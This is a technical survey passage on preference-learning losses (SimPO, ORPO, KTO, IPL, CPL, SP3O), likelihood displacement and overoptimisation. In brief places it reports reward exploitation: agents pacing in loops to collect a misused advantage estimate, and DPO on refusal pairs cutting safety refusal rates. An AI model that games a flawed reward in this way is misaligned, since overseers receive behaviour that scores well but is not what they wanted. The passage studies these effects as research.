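### SimPO: dropping the reference policy

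Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, change the score that goes into the logistic loss. SimPO (Simple Preference Optimization) scores an answer by the average log-probability of its tokens:

loss = −log σ( (β/|chosen|) log π(chosen|x) − (β/|rejected|) log π(rejected|x) − γ )

Here |chosen| and |rejected| are the lengths of the answers in tokens, and γ is the target gap between the scores. With β = 2 and γ = 1, both within the usual range, a pair's weight falls to one half only when the chosen answer's tokens are typically about 1.65 times as probable as the rejected answer's.

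The argument for this score is that it is close to what a chatbot uses to generate text, which is its own probabilities without a reference policy. Meng and colleagues found that even after DPO training, the chosen answer had the higher average log-probability in only about half of the training pairs. Dividing by length matters because every extra token lowers an answer's total log-probability. Without the division, SimPO's models wrote longer and worse answers.

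SimPO doesn't run the reference policy, but this saves only a modest amount of compute because DPO needs to run it only once over the data. SimPO's loss also has no explicit term that keeps the policy close to the starting model. Meng and colleagues report that the policy stays close anyway because of a small learning rate, varied data and the robustness of large models. Hu and colleagues warn that training SimPO to convergence always leads to overfitting. That seems right, because the logistic loss still falls as the margin between the preferred and rejected responses grows, however large the margin already is, and γ only shifts the point at which the gradient weakens.

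SimPO calls the average log-probability of a response an implicit reward, but it isn't one in the strict sense. It contains no ratio to a reference policy, and because the log-probability is divided by length, the trained policy does not solve the reward-minus-penalty problem with that score as the reward.

### ORPO: one stage of training

ORPO (Odds Ratio Preference Optimization) also has no reference policy, and it removes the separate round of supervised fine-tuning as well. Its loss adds a preference term to ordinary imitation of the chosen answer:

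loss = −log p(chosen|x) − λ log σ( log odds(chosen|x) − log odds(rejected|x) ), where odds = p / (1 − p)

In this formula, p is the typical probability per token (the exponential of SimPO's average log-probability), because the probability of a whole answer is so small that its odds would be almost equal to it. The weight λ sets how much the comparison counts. A developer can start from a raw language model and finish in one training run, but must assume that the chosen answers are good enough to imitate, not just better than the rejected ones. ORPO has no implicit reward in the strict sense either, since nobody derived the odds from the reward-minus-penalty objective.

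ORPO's single stage saves a step but produces a worse model. *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov et al., 2025) compares one-stage and two-stage training on Llama 3.1 8B, an open model. It reports win rates, corrected for response length, on AlpacaEval 2, a set of 805 questions on which GPT-4 Turbo is both the opponent and the judge. One-stage ORPO won 14.8% of the time. Fine-tuning first, and then training on the preference term alone, raised this to 24.1%, about level with DPO's 23.4%.

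### KTO: learning without pairs

KTO (Kahneman–Tversky Optimization) needs only single answers that someone has marked as good or bad, such as the thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks that a chatbot collects. Writing s for an answer's implicit reward, β log(π/π_ref), the loss is

- λ_D · (1 − σ(s − b)) for a good answer
- λ_U · (1 − σ(b − s)) for a bad one

The baseline b is β times an estimate of the KL divergence between the policy and the reference policy. Training raises the rewards of good answers above the baseline and lowers those of bad answers below it. The weights λ_D and λ_U let the trainer compensate when one kind of label is much more common. The method is named after Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, whose prospect theory describes how people judge gains and losses from a reference point, often giving losses more weight. *KTO* (2024) presents the method as maximising the usefulness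 of answers to people, whereas DPO maximises the likelihood of their choices.

Unlike DPO's loss, this one flattens out at both ends. A good answer 5 points below the baseline gets a push of only 0.007, against 0.25 for one level with it. KTO therefore largely gives up on examples that it has badly wrong, which is a help if the label was a mistake and a handicap if the example was just hard. (Losses designed for mistaken labels come later.)

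KTO keeps the reference policy and DPO's formula for the implicit reward, but part of the justification no longer holds, because the unknown constant β log Z(x) cancels only when two answers to the same prompt are compared, and KTO scores answers one at a time. KTO instead subtracts a single baseline shared across many prompts, which assumes that "good" means roughly the same thing from one prompt to the next. Hu and colleagues also object that training blocks the gradient through certain parts of the loss, so the updates do not exactly minimise it and training could in principle fail to converge.

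### How much the choice of loss matters

Papers introducing these methods usually report clear gains. Meng and colleagues found that SimPO beat DPO by up to 6.4 points on AlpacaEval 2. With Mistral 7B, an open base model, the scores were 21.5% for SimPO, 15.1% for DPO, 14.7% for ORPO, 13.1% for KTO and 11.8% for IPO.

Gorbatovski and colleagues repeated the Mistral experiment with the same two training datasets as part of a much larger comparison, and this time IPO came first, at 24.5%. They compared eight losses, generally trying at least six values of β and up to four learning rates for each, and used about 651 GPU-days in total. IPO's best τ on Mistral was 0.001, which puts the target for h at 500. A target that high barely limits h, so IPO did best when its distinguishing feature had almost no effect. On Llama 3.1 8B, the best β was 0.003 for DPO and 1.0 for SimPO, so any comparison at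 a shared β is close to meaningless.

After tuning, the differences were mostly small. On Reddit summaries with a 3-billion-parameter model, all eight losses won between 87% and 93% of the time. The 8-billion-parameter model showed a clearer split on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult technical prompts:

| Loss | Arena-Hard win rate |
|---|---|
| None (fine-tuned model only) | 2.6% |
| DPO, IPO, SimPO, ORPO | 19.0–21.5% |
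| Four losses that score each answer separately | 13.5–17.3% |

The first four losses depend on the difference between two answers' scores. The other four raise the chosen answer's score and lower the rejected one's independently. Gorbatovski and colleagues think these independent losses waste some of the model's capacity on shifting both scores together, which doesn't change the answers' order. KTO also scores answers one at a time, but it was not among the eight.

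The same split appeared with a 14-billion-parameter model on maths problems, where a program rather than a judge checked the answers. DPO and ORPO averaged 32.8%, IPO 32.3% and SimPO 31.5%, while the four separate-scoring losses all averaged about 31%. The fine-tuned model had scored 24.0%. The losses in the better group did not always perform alike. On Mistral, SimPO scored 22.3% on Arena-Hard, more than six points above another loss in the group, but it was the weakest of the four at maths.

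*Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion using more repeated runs. It tests 20 variants of DPO on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, running each five times and correcting statistically for the number of comparisons. On school-level maths problems, the choice of loss changed scores by about 1 percentage point, while the broader type of training changed them by about 10 and model size by about 50. The paper concludes that plain DPO is a safe default.

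Tuning can easily matter more than the choice of loss. ORPO normally has no β, but when Gorbatovski and colleagues added one and tuned it, ORPO's AlpacaEval score rose by 3.5 points. Data matters too. Meng and colleagues got significantly better results from SimPO just by using a stronger reward model to pick the chosen and rejected answers. Lambert argues that the algorithm matters far less than the base model and the data.

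## Learning from comparisons of behaviour in control tasks

The losses in the previous section treat a whole answer as one action, and the task ends when the answer does. A robot or a game character acts many times, and each action changes the situation it faces next. People who judge such a system usually compare short clips of its behaviour, often from the middle of a task. A clip can look bad because of a mistake made before it began, or look fine even though a crash follows. Any training method therefore has to assume something about how people weigh what happens before and after the clip.

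The mathematics needs a few more symbols. The *state* s is the situation at one moment, such as the positions of a robot's joints. A reward r(s, a) now follows every action, and a discount factor γ, usually just below 1, makes later rewards count a little less. Three quantities describe the future:

- V(s), the *value* of a state, is the total reward the policy can expect from s onwards.
- Q(s, a) is the same total if the policy first takes action a and then carries on as usual.
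- A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s) is the *advantage* of the action.

An asterisk marks the versions for the best possible policy. A*(s, a) is zero for the best action in a state and negative for every worse one, so it measures how much expected return is lost by taking a worse action.

### What a preference says about a clip

Christiano and colleagues assumed that people prefer the clip in which the agent collects more reward. The sum of the rewards in a clip is its *partial return*, and the Bradley–Terry model becomes

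P(clip 1 preferred to clip 2) = σ( Σ r over clip 1 − Σ r over clip 2 )

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, argue that predicting preferences from partial return, the sum of rewards within a clip, leaves out things people care about. Suppose a task gives a reward of −1 for every step until the agent reaches a goal. A clip of two steps straight towards the goal and a clip of two steps directly away from it both have a partial return of −2, so the model predicts an even split. The model also favours a clip of a car speeding towards a brick wall that ends just before the impact over a clip of a car that swerves out of a seemingly unavoidable crash with only a scrape, because the first clip contains no penalty yet.

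Their alternative is that people judge how far the behaviour falls short of the best possible behaviour:

regret(clip) = −Σ A*(s, a) over the clip

P(clip 1 preferred to clip 2) = σ( regret(clip 2) − regret(clip 1) )

When actions have predictable results, the sum simplifies to V*(start) − (reward collected + V*(end)), so regret takes account of where the clip starts and ends. Walking towards the goal has a regret of 0. Walking two steps away from it has a regret of 4, two for the wasted steps and two for the walk back, and the model predicts that people choose the better clip 98% of the time. The models also differ in how they treat luck. Buying a lottery ticket that wins has a high partial return, but it still has positive regret because the purchase was a poor decision.

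Knox and colleagues also compare what an algorithm with unlimited data could learn from preferences that follow each model. They prove that preferences based on regret always contain enough information to recover the best policies, while preferences based on partial return sometimes don't. In one of their examples, a safe action earns 0, and a risky one has an even chance of winning some prize or losing 10. The risk is worth taking if the prize is 11 but not if it is 9. A judge who always picks the clip with more reward ranks winning above safety and safety above losing in both cases, so the algorithm can't tell from these choices which action is better.

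Another failure can come from adding a constant to the reward, which was harmless for single answers. In a task that ends when the agent reaches a goal, adding 2 to a reward of −1 per step makes it +1 per step, so the best policy becomes avoiding the goal forever. Partial-return preferences between clips of equal length stay the same, because the constant adds the same amount to both returns.

To see which model better fits real people's choices, Knox and colleagues built a delivery game on a 10×10 grid, with 50 points for reaching the destination, a penalty of 50 for hitting a sheep, and small penalties for the road surface. They taught workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk the rules, described the rewards as dollars, and asked each to judge 40 to 50 pairs of clips. After removing people who misunderstood the task, they had 1,812 choices from 50 people. Regret predicted held-out choices better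 than partial return, but neither predicted them well. The average loss was 0.57 for regret and 0.62 for partial return, against 0.69 for guessing, which means the models assigned a typical human choice probabilities of about 57% and 54%.

The difference between the models mattered more when data was scarce. With about 18 to 90 preferences, the regret model led to near-optimal policies more often than the partial return model, but with about 180 or more, both always did. These results include a second batch of pairs that the team collected purely to help the partial return model, whose policies did worse than random ones without it. Still, the participants knew the exact reward function and played a small game without randomness. The regret model assumes that judges can recognise the best behaviour when they see it, which is less plausible for a robot with dozens of joints.

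The regret model is also harder to train with, because every change to the learned reward changes the best policy, and with it every value of A*. Knox and colleagues dealt with this by estimating A* from a library of policies prepared in advance, in a setting where the reward was a weighted sum of known features. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) describes partial return as still appealing because it is simpler to learn with and has far more research behind it.

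### Mistaking an advantage for a reward

The partial return and regret formulas both add up a quantity over each clip and compare the sums, so a network fitted to people's choices will learn whatever quantity people actually used. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) conclude in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* that, if people judge by regret, systems built on partial return learn an approximation of A*, which the second stage then treats as a reward.

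The mistake is harmless if A* is perfect. The best action in every state has an advantage of 0 and every other action has a negative advantage, so an agent that maximises the total will always take the best action. Learning is even easier than with the true reward, because the feedback at each step already contains everything the agent needs to know about the future. But reinforcement learning is unnecessary, because anyone who has A* can pick the action with the highest advantage in each state.

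A learned advantage estimate causes problems when used as a reward because its highest value in a state is not exactly 0. Suppose stepping left has an estimated advantage of 0.1 and stepping back has 0. The agent can then pace back and forth forever, collecting 0.1 each time. If every such loop has a negative total, the agent will instead rush to end the task in any way it can, which is wrong when the best policy is to keep going. In 1,080 training runs on small grid worlds, using the estimate as a reward and picking the action with the highest advantage gave different results in 75. In 73 of those, whether the highest loop total was positive or negative predicted which approach would do better.

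Knox and colleagues found a partial remedy, which is to include clips that continue past the end of a task, where nothing happens and the reward is zero. This keeps the estimates near 0, but not exactly at 0. They warn that an arbitrary bias towards or away from finishing the task often remains.

They also apply the idea to chatbots. Developers train a reward model on single replies and then treat each reply as a complete task, although a conversation may run for many turns. This is hard to justify if the score is a reward, because a good early reply should also get credit for its effect on later turns. If the score is an advantage, it already includes that effect, so choosing the highest-scoring reply is correct. This justifies the usual practice only if labellers consider later turns when they compare replies.

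### Inverse Preference Learning: a reward from a Q-function

Most methods for robot control already learn a Q-function in their second stage. Hejna and Sadigh (2023), in *Inverse Preference Learning*, point out that this makes the reward network redundant. The Bellman equation, the basic identity of reinforcement learning, relates the two:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ E[V(s′)]

where s′ is the next state. For a fixed policy it can be solved for the reward:

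r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ E[V(s′)]

If an action has a Q-value of 10 and leads to a state worth 9, then with a discount factor γ of 0.99 its reward must be 10 − 8.91 = 1.09. Inverse Preference Learning (IPL) computes rewards from Q in this way, uses them in place of r in the partial-return model, and adjusts Q until they predict people's choices. DPO similarly expresses rewards in terms of the policy's probabilities, and Hejna and Sadigh show that IPL reduces to DPO's formula when a task has only one step.

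IPL still needs reinforcement learning. It alternates between fitting Q to the preferences and updating V to reflect the best actions found using Q, then trains a policy to favour actions whose Q-value exceeds V. It also needs a penalty on the squared size of the implied rewards, because the preferences don't fix the overall level of the reward and the Q-values can otherwise increase indefinitely. When Hejna and Sadigh removed the penalty, the score on one simulated hopping task fell from 74 to 10.

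Inverse preference learning (IPL) was tested on eight datasets of human preferences, covering simulated walking and hopping robots and robot arms that lift objects. The main comparison was with an ordinary reward model followed by the same reinforcement learning algorithm. IPL is reported as equal or better on six of the eight datasets, counting scores within 5% of each other as ties. Its average score is higher on only two, and across all eight the explicit reward model averages 83.7 against IPL's 79.2. IPL's results varied less between runs, with an average standard deviation of 4.8 against 8.2 for the reward model.

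IPL used 279,000 parameters, modestly fewer than the ordinary reward model's 348,000 and far fewer than the 2.9 million in Preference Transformer, a more elaborate reward model that IPL beat on five of the eight datasets. IPL also did somewhat better when both methods were limited to about 14,000 parameters. Its main weakness is that the implied reward and the policy change together, so each is fitted to a target that keeps changing. On some datasets its scores peaked early in training and then declined.

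### Contrastive Preference Learning: the policy as an advantage

IPL removes the reward network but keeps the partial-return model of preferences. *Contrastive Preference Learning* (Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues, 2023) uses a regret-based model instead, which removes the need for a Q-function as well.

They use a version of reinforcement learning in which the agent earns a bonus, weighted by a number α, for keeping its behaviour random. The best policy then satisfies

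A*(s, a) = α log π*(a|s)

so an action's advantage can be read directly from its probability. Substituting this into the regret model gives the loss for Contrastive Preference Learning (CPL):

loss = −log σ( α Σ γᵗ log π(a|s) over the chosen clip − α Σ γᵗ log π(a|s) over the rejected clip )

where t counts the steps within a clip. Training needs only the clips, the labels and the policy, and each step is ordinary supervised learning. With a penalty for leaving a reference policy in place of the bonus for randomness, and with clips one action long that begin in the same state, the formula becomes DPO's.

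CPL can also compare clips with different starting points, whereas β log Z(x) in DPO cancels only when the starting point is the same. The counterpart of that term in a control task is the value of the state, which is already subtracted in an advantage. CPL also avoids the arbitrary loops described earlier. The probabilities of all actions in a state must add up to 1, so they can't all shift up or down by a constant, and the advantages the policy implies are always correct for *some* reward function.

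With limited data, many policies fit the labels equally well, including some that favour actions absent from the data. Hejna and colleagues handle this by multiplying the rejected clip's sum of discounted log-probabilities by a number λ between 0 and 1. Suppose the sums for both clips rise by 10. The loss without λ doesn't change, but with λ at 0.5 the rejected clip's rise counts for only 5, so the loss falls. Training therefore favours policies that stay close to the behaviour in the data.

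The main experiments used six tasks from MetaWorld, a benchmark in which a simulated robot arm does things such as opening drawers and pressing buttons. The data consisted of 64-step clips from policies that succeeded about half the time. Of the other methods trained on this data, the strongest learned a reward model first and then a policy. When the policies received the robot's exact state, CPL did better than this method on five of the six tasks with only one comparison for every two clips. When the policies received camera images, CPL did better on four tasks and tied on one if every clip was compared with every other, but the two methods performed about equally with sparse comparisons. CPL's network had 2.1 million parameters and trained in 10.2 hours, compared with 9.6 million parameters and 16.5 hours for the other method.

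A program supplied all those labels based on regret, as CPL assumes. It could also compare every pair of the 2,500 clips, giving about 3.1 million comparisons, which people could provide only by ranking the whole set. So the results show that CPL works well when its assumption holds and comparisons are plentiful.

The tests with human labels gave less clear results. They used four datasets with 100 or 500 preferences each, too few for CPL to learn from directly. Hejna and colleagues therefore first trained a model to predict which of two clips a person would prefer, then used it to label many more pairs. IPL's tests included the same four datasets, and the table shows both sets of results. A score of 100 roughly matches an expert policy.

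| Dataset | Reward model (IPL paper) | IPL | Reward model (CPL paper) | CPL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, expert data included | 103.0 | 74.5 | 88.6 | 109.1 |
| Hopper, early training data | 70.2 | 73.6 | 60.2 | 72.4 |
| Walker, expert data included | 109.1 | 108.5 | 99.9 | 109.2 |
| Walker, early training data | 68.8 | 59.9 | 71.6 | 48.3 |

The score of the baseline with a reward model differs by up to 14 points between the papers, so gaps of that size between methods mean little. CPL trails by 23 points on the last dataset, which is too much to dismiss in that way. Hejna and colleagues suspect that the labels there don't follow regret, because a single person produced them using preplanned rules. If so, the result illustrates the risk of building a model of human judgement into the loss. CPL also assumes that the trainer knows how heavily the judge discounts the future, which would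 be hard to determine in practice.

### Training the reward and the policy together

A different line of work keeps the explicit reward model but changes how it learns. The usual loss measures only how well the rewards predict the labels, even though what people care about is how a policy trained on those rewards will behave. Joint training adjusts the reward according to how the resulting policy behaves.

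This gives two problems, one inside the other. Write ν for the parameters of the reward model and θ for those of the policy:

- inner problem: find θ*(ν), the policy that collects the most reward under the reward model ν
- outer problem: find the ν for which G(ν, θ*(ν)) is highest, where G scores the outcome against human preferences

The name for this arrangement is *bilevel optimisation*. To improve ν, the trainer needs the gradient of G, and the chain rule splits it into two parts:

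dG/dν = ∂G/∂ν + (dθ*/dν) · ∂G/∂θ

The first part is the reward model's direct effect on the score. The second is its effect through the policy, and ordinary training leaves it out. The difficult factor in the second part is dθ*/dν, which describes how the finished policy would shift if the reward changed slightly.

Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *PARL*, derive it from the fact that at the best policy, a small change in θ no longer increases the expected reward J. Differentiating that condition gives

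dθ*/dν = −(∂²J/∂ν∂θ) · (∂²J/∂θ²)⁻¹

The last factor is the inverse of a matrix with a row and a column for every parameter of the policy. For a network the size of CPL's, with 2.1 million parameters, the matrix would have more than 4 trillion entries, so nobody can compute its inverse exactly. The inner problem also takes a lot of computation, since in principle the policy must train to completion before each change to the reward. The PARL algorithm instead takes a fixed number of policy steps and treats the result as the best policy.

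In PARL's version of preference learning, G measures how well the reward model predicts people's choices between clips produced by the trained policy. Earlier systems also collected new clips as the policy changed and refitted the reward to them, but they treated those clips as fixed data. PARL accounts for how changing the reward would change the clips. Chakraborty and colleagues report that this cut the number of samples needed by up to 63% on simulated robot tasks. Their convergence proof requires the inner problem to have a single best solution, which deep networks don't guarantee. A reward may also score well under this objective because it leads the policy to produce clips that are easy to tell apart, whether or not the behaviour is good.

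Meta-Reward-Net, which came out a year earlier, uses a much cheaper approximation. Liu, Bai and colleagues (2022), in *Meta-Reward-Net*, replace "train to completion" with a single step. Each round works like this:

1. Copy the Q-function and update the copy once, using the current rewards.
2. Use the copy to predict the human labels, by comparing the Q-values at the start of the two clips.
3. Work backwards through the update to find how each reward affected those predictions, and adjust the reward model.
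4. Discard the copy, then update the real Q-function and the policy with the new rewards.

The gradient in the third step raises the reward for an action if increasing its Q-value would make the predictions more accurate, and lowers the reward if it would make them less accurate. Computing this gradient takes only one extra update and one extra backward pass, with no large matrix. However, the method accounts for only one update ahead. The test in the second step is also rough, because it uses only the first state and action of each clip.

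The method keeps the ordinary preference loss alongside the new one, and its designers consider both necessary. On simulated arm and locomotion tasks, it outperformed earlier systems that learn a reward model from preferences, most clearly when labels were few. One would expect joint training to help most in that case, since a reward model can fit a few hundred labels and still be wrong in many ways.

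### Recent methods that skip the reward model

CPL and IPL can learn from a fixed set of clips. *SP3O* (Segment Pairwise Proximal Policy Optimization; Assmus, Zhang and Ying, 2026) instead collects new comparisons throughout training. It has no reward model or value function, and unlike many earlier direct methods, it allows for random outcomes in the environment.

It rests on a third account of what people judge, in which they add the reward collected in the clip to a rough guess of how well the same agent would do afterwards. Like regret, this account distinguishes walking towards a goal from walking away from it, but it doesn't require the judge to know the best possible behaviour.

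In each round, the algorithm cuts the current policy's behaviour into clips and pairs them at random. Several judges vote on each pair, and the log-odds of the vote estimate the gap between the clips. If 40 of 50 judges prefer the first clip, the estimated gap is log(40/10), or 1.39. A unanimous vote would give an infinite gap, the problem that motivated IPO. The algorithm then makes the policy more likely to take the actions in the first clip in proportion to the gap, or less likely if the gap is negative, with a limit on each change like PPO's.

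How long should a clip be? If N is the total number of steps that the judges watch, L the length of a clip and ν here the largest error in a judge's guess about the future, then with probability 1 − δ the error in estimating the policy's value is at most

(1/(1 − γ)) · √(L log(2/δ)/N) + γ^(L−1) · ν

Longer clips increase the first term, because the same viewing time covers fewer clips, but shrink the second, because the guess is about a more distant future. Experiments on a simulated running robot showed the same pattern, and the best clip length increased as the judges watched more.

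Assmus and colleagues compared SP3O with three other methods that have no reward model, including an online version of DPO that compares whole runs. On three simulated robots, SP3O did best on the longest tasks with at least one of its three clip lengths, while most of the other methods did worse as tasks got longer. The researchers also trained GPT-J to write less toxic text, using single sentences as clips. SP3O beat online DPO and did about as well as a third method, P3O, on shorter texts, and it learned faster than both on longer ones.

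However, the method needs a huge number of labels. The robot experiments simulated 50 votes for every pair of clips. For a task of 1,000 steps and clips of 20 steps, that comes to about 11 million judgements in one training run, whereas Christiano and colleagues' reward model needed about 700. Assmus and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest using an AI judge or a learned model of preferences, though a learned model could bring back the faults of a reward model. They did not compare their method with one that uses a reward model, so the experiments can't show what is lost or gained by leaving the reward model out.

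Some tasks provide a numerical reward as well as human opinions, and Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues (2025), in *Fusing Rewards and Preferences in Reinforcement Learning*, turn both into the same kind of data. Their Dual-Feedback Actor learns from pairs of actions in one state, with the loss

loss = −log σ( α [ log π(chosen|s) − log π(rejected|s) ] )

which is CPL's loss for clips one action long. Where people have compared actions, the algorithm uses their labels. Where it has only rewards, it learns a Q-function from them and creates its own pairs. It takes an action stored from earlier experience and another that the agent took in the most similar stored state, and marks the one with the higher Q-value as chosen.

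Khorasani and colleagues prove that if preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model applied to the optimal Q-values, the policy that minimises their loss is the one that Soft Actor-Critic, a standard control algorithm, would find from the true rewards. On six control tasks, their method matched or beat Soft Actor-Critic using pairs it generated itself. In a grid world with random outcomes and partly simulated preferences, it outperformed methods that first learn a reward model and performed nearly as well as one given the true reward.

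### Where a separate reward still wins

The case for keeping a reward model is strongest when the environment may change. A reward for reaching a charging station remains correct if someone moves a wall, but a policy, an advantage or a Q-function depends on the old layout and may still favour a corridor that is now blocked. With a separate reward, the developer can train a new policy for the new layout without collecting more preferences. Knox and colleagues give better generalisation when the dynamics change as one reason to want a true reward function from preferences. This benefit depends on the network having learned a reward. If people judge by regret and the network has learned an advantage instead, what it has learned also depends on the old layout.

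Reward models can also transfer between tasks. *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL* (2022) trains a reward model on preferences from many earlier tasks so that it can adapt to a new one after a few comparisons. *Generalizing Reward Modeling for Out-of-Distribution Preference Learning* (2024) similarly applies the bilevel idea to language models. It adjusts a single reward model according to how well policies trained on it perform across a range of tasks, then freezes the reward model and uses it to train a policy for a kind of text that was not in the preference data.

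## What training does to the probabilities of answers

DPO's loss depends only on the margin between the chosen answer and the rejected one, so it can fall while the chosen answer becomes less likely. Suppose both answers start with a log-probability of −10, and training lowers the chosen answer's to −14 and the rejected one's to −30. With β at 0.1, the margin grows from 0 to 1.6 and the loss drops from 0.69 to 0.18. The loss would be the same if the chosen answer had risen to −6 and the rejected one had fallen to −22. In the first case, though, the model has become 55 times less likely to write the chosen answer.

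The probabilities of all possible answers add up to 1, so any probability the pair loses must go to answers outside it. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) gave the name *likelihood displacement* to the fall in the chosen answers' average log-probability. It calls the displacement benign if the answers that gain probability are about as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

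### Where the lost probability goes

Several teams had already noticed the fall in the chosen answer's probability and attributed it to limited model capacity, answers with many tokens, training with many pairs at once, or the earlier round of fine-tuning. Razin and colleagues ruled out most of these explanations. They gave models statements to agree or disagree with in one word, and ran DPO on a single prompt with a single pair of words. The chosen word's probability still fell by at least 21 percentage points in every setting. The table shows the largest fall during training, averaged over ten runs with different prompts.

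| Model | Trained to prefer | Chosen word's probability | Some of the words that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | other spellings of "yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | other spellings of "sure", Maybe, No, Never |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | other spellings of "no", Yes |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | other spellings of "no", Yes, Yeah |

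The shift in the first row is harmless. In the other rows, the two words are close in meaning, and some of the probability went to words that mean the opposite. The same thing happened with IPO, and with models that had not been through the earlier fine-tuning.

A language model picks a token by first turning the text so far into a list of numbers, the *hidden vector*. Every token in the vocabulary also has a vector, and the better it matches the hidden vector, the more probable the token. Training a model to prefer No to Never moves the hidden vector in the direction of No's vector minus Never's. The subtraction removes what the two words share, which is mostly their negative meaning. What remains may match Yes better than No, in which case training makes Yes more probable relative to No.

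In an invented example with two-number vectors, No is (−1, 1), Never is (−2, −1) and Yes is (1, 1). Subtracting Never from No gives (1, 2). One step in that direction raises the score of No by 1 and the score of Yes by 3, and lowers the score of Never by 4. A model that began at 85% No, 10% Yes and 5% Never ends at 53% No, 46% Yes and almost 0% Never. The loss has fallen because the ratio of No to Never has grown from 17 to about 2,500, even though No has become less likely and Yes much more likely.

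For longer answers, the hidden vectors at each token matter as well. Razin and colleagues derive a measure of how alike two answers look to the model, the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score:

CHES = ⟨H(chosen), H(rejected)⟩ − ‖H(chosen)‖²

Here H is the sum of the hidden vectors along an answer, and the angle brackets are an inner product. The derivation assumes that training can adjust each hidden vector freely, which isn't true of a real network, but the score still predicted changes in the chosen answers' log-probability well. When the researchers trained models on sets of 512 pairs with different scores, the sets with higher scores always lowered this log-probability more, and those with the lowest scores raised it. Earlier work had proposed counting the edits needed to turn one answer into the other, but that count predicted almost none of the change.

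Displacement was most harmful in a test of safety training. Researchers took two chatbots that already refused most unsafe requests, had each write two answers to every prompt in a set of unsafe requests, and labelled refusals as better. For more than 70% of the prompts, both answers were refusals, and a reward model had to pick the better one. After DPO, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and Gemma-2B-IT's fell from 80.5% to 54.8%. The training didn't reward helpfulness, so the usual trade-off between safety and helpfulness doesn't explain the drop. As with No and Never, training on two similar answers moved probability to answers with the opposite meaning.

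### The squeezing effect

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, start from a different part of the loss, the downward push on the rejected answer. Pushing down one token raises the scores of the others in proportion to their current probabilities, so the most probable token gains the most. Suppose four tokens have probabilities of 60%, 30%, 9% and 1%, and training pushes down the last one. A fairly large step (a learning rate of 2, applied directly to the scores) changes these to 75%, 21%, 4% and 0.05%. The most probable token gains 15 points, mostly from the two middle tokens, because the rejected token had only one point to lose. Ren and Sutherland call this the *squeezing effect*.

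If the rejected token is instead the most likely one, the same step lowers its probability from 60% to 29% and raises the probability of every other token. Squeezing is therefore worst when the rejected answer was already unlikely, which is common when the pairs come from another model or from people.

To see whether this happens in real training, Ren and Sutherland fine-tuned small models (up to 2.8 billion parameters) on 5,000 pairs and tracked the log-probabilities of many kinds of answer, including paraphrases of the chosen and rejected ones. All of these fell during DPO. The log-probability of the sequence built by taking the model's most probable token at each position rose from −113 to −63 over eight epochs (passes through the data), faster than that of the chosen answers had risen during supervised fine-tuning. The most probable token is not necessarily a good one, and Ren and Sutherland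 suspect that this concentration of probability is why some models repeat phrases after DPO.

The two accounts are compatible, but neither explains every case. Similarity better explains the refusal experiment, because the models wrote both answers themselves and the rejected ones were probably not very unlikely. Squeezing explains why even paraphrases of the chosen answer lose probability when the data come from a source other than the model. More recent work extends the squeezing account. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) finds squeezing in models that handle images as well as text, and attributes it to rejected answers that the model already ranks far below the chosen ones, which can produce a large, noisy gradient even though their loss is small. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) traces the effect to directions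 in which the loss curves steeply, where errors grow fastest when training lowers an answer's probability. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) applies the analysis to GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, and derives a score for identifying harmful tokens before an update.

### When a fall matters

Training can be expected to lower the chosen answers' probability somewhat. The reference policy has usually been trained to imitate the chosen answers, so they resemble samples from it. The average of log(π/π_ref) over samples from the reference policy is −KL(π_ref ‖ π), which is negative unless the two policies are identical. Any change from the reference policy, good or bad, therefore tends to lower the chosen answers' average log-probability.

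Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, checked whether a fall in the chosen answers' implicit reward does harm. As that reward fell, the win rate of their summarisers first rose and only later declined. The win rate can rise because a text has many good summaries, so probability taken from the chosen ones can move to other good ones.

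A maths problem has few correct answers, so when a correct answer loses probability, most of it goes to wrong ones. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) cites four studies in which DPO tended to make models worse at maths and reasoning, and suggests displacement as a reason. Safety training has the same weakness when the alternative to a refusal is a harmful answer.

### Overoptimisation without a reward model

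The later drop in win rate is overoptimisation, which researchers first studied in the two-stage method. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human judges, trained a second reward model on its labels, and measured how the gold score changed as they optimised against the second. The usual explanation is that the policy keeps producing new answers that the learned reward model overrates. DPO also overoptimises, even though it never uses a reward model to score new answers.

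It isn't. Rafailov and colleagues trained summarisers of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters with DPO, IPO and SLiC, each at seven values of β, and had GPT-4 compare the results with human summaries. With all three losses, win rates rose and then fell as the policy moved away from the reference policy. With weak penalties, the best checkpoint often came after only a quarter of the first epoch. The 1-billion-parameter model got worse almost immediately, while the largest one trained with IPO hardly declined at all. The curve that Gao and colleagues had fitted for reinforcement learning also fitted here:

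quality = d(a − b log d), where d = √KL(π ‖ π_ref)

and a and b are constants fitted to the data. It had about half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. A quadratic in d did about as well, however, so the shape of the curve is better established than the formula.

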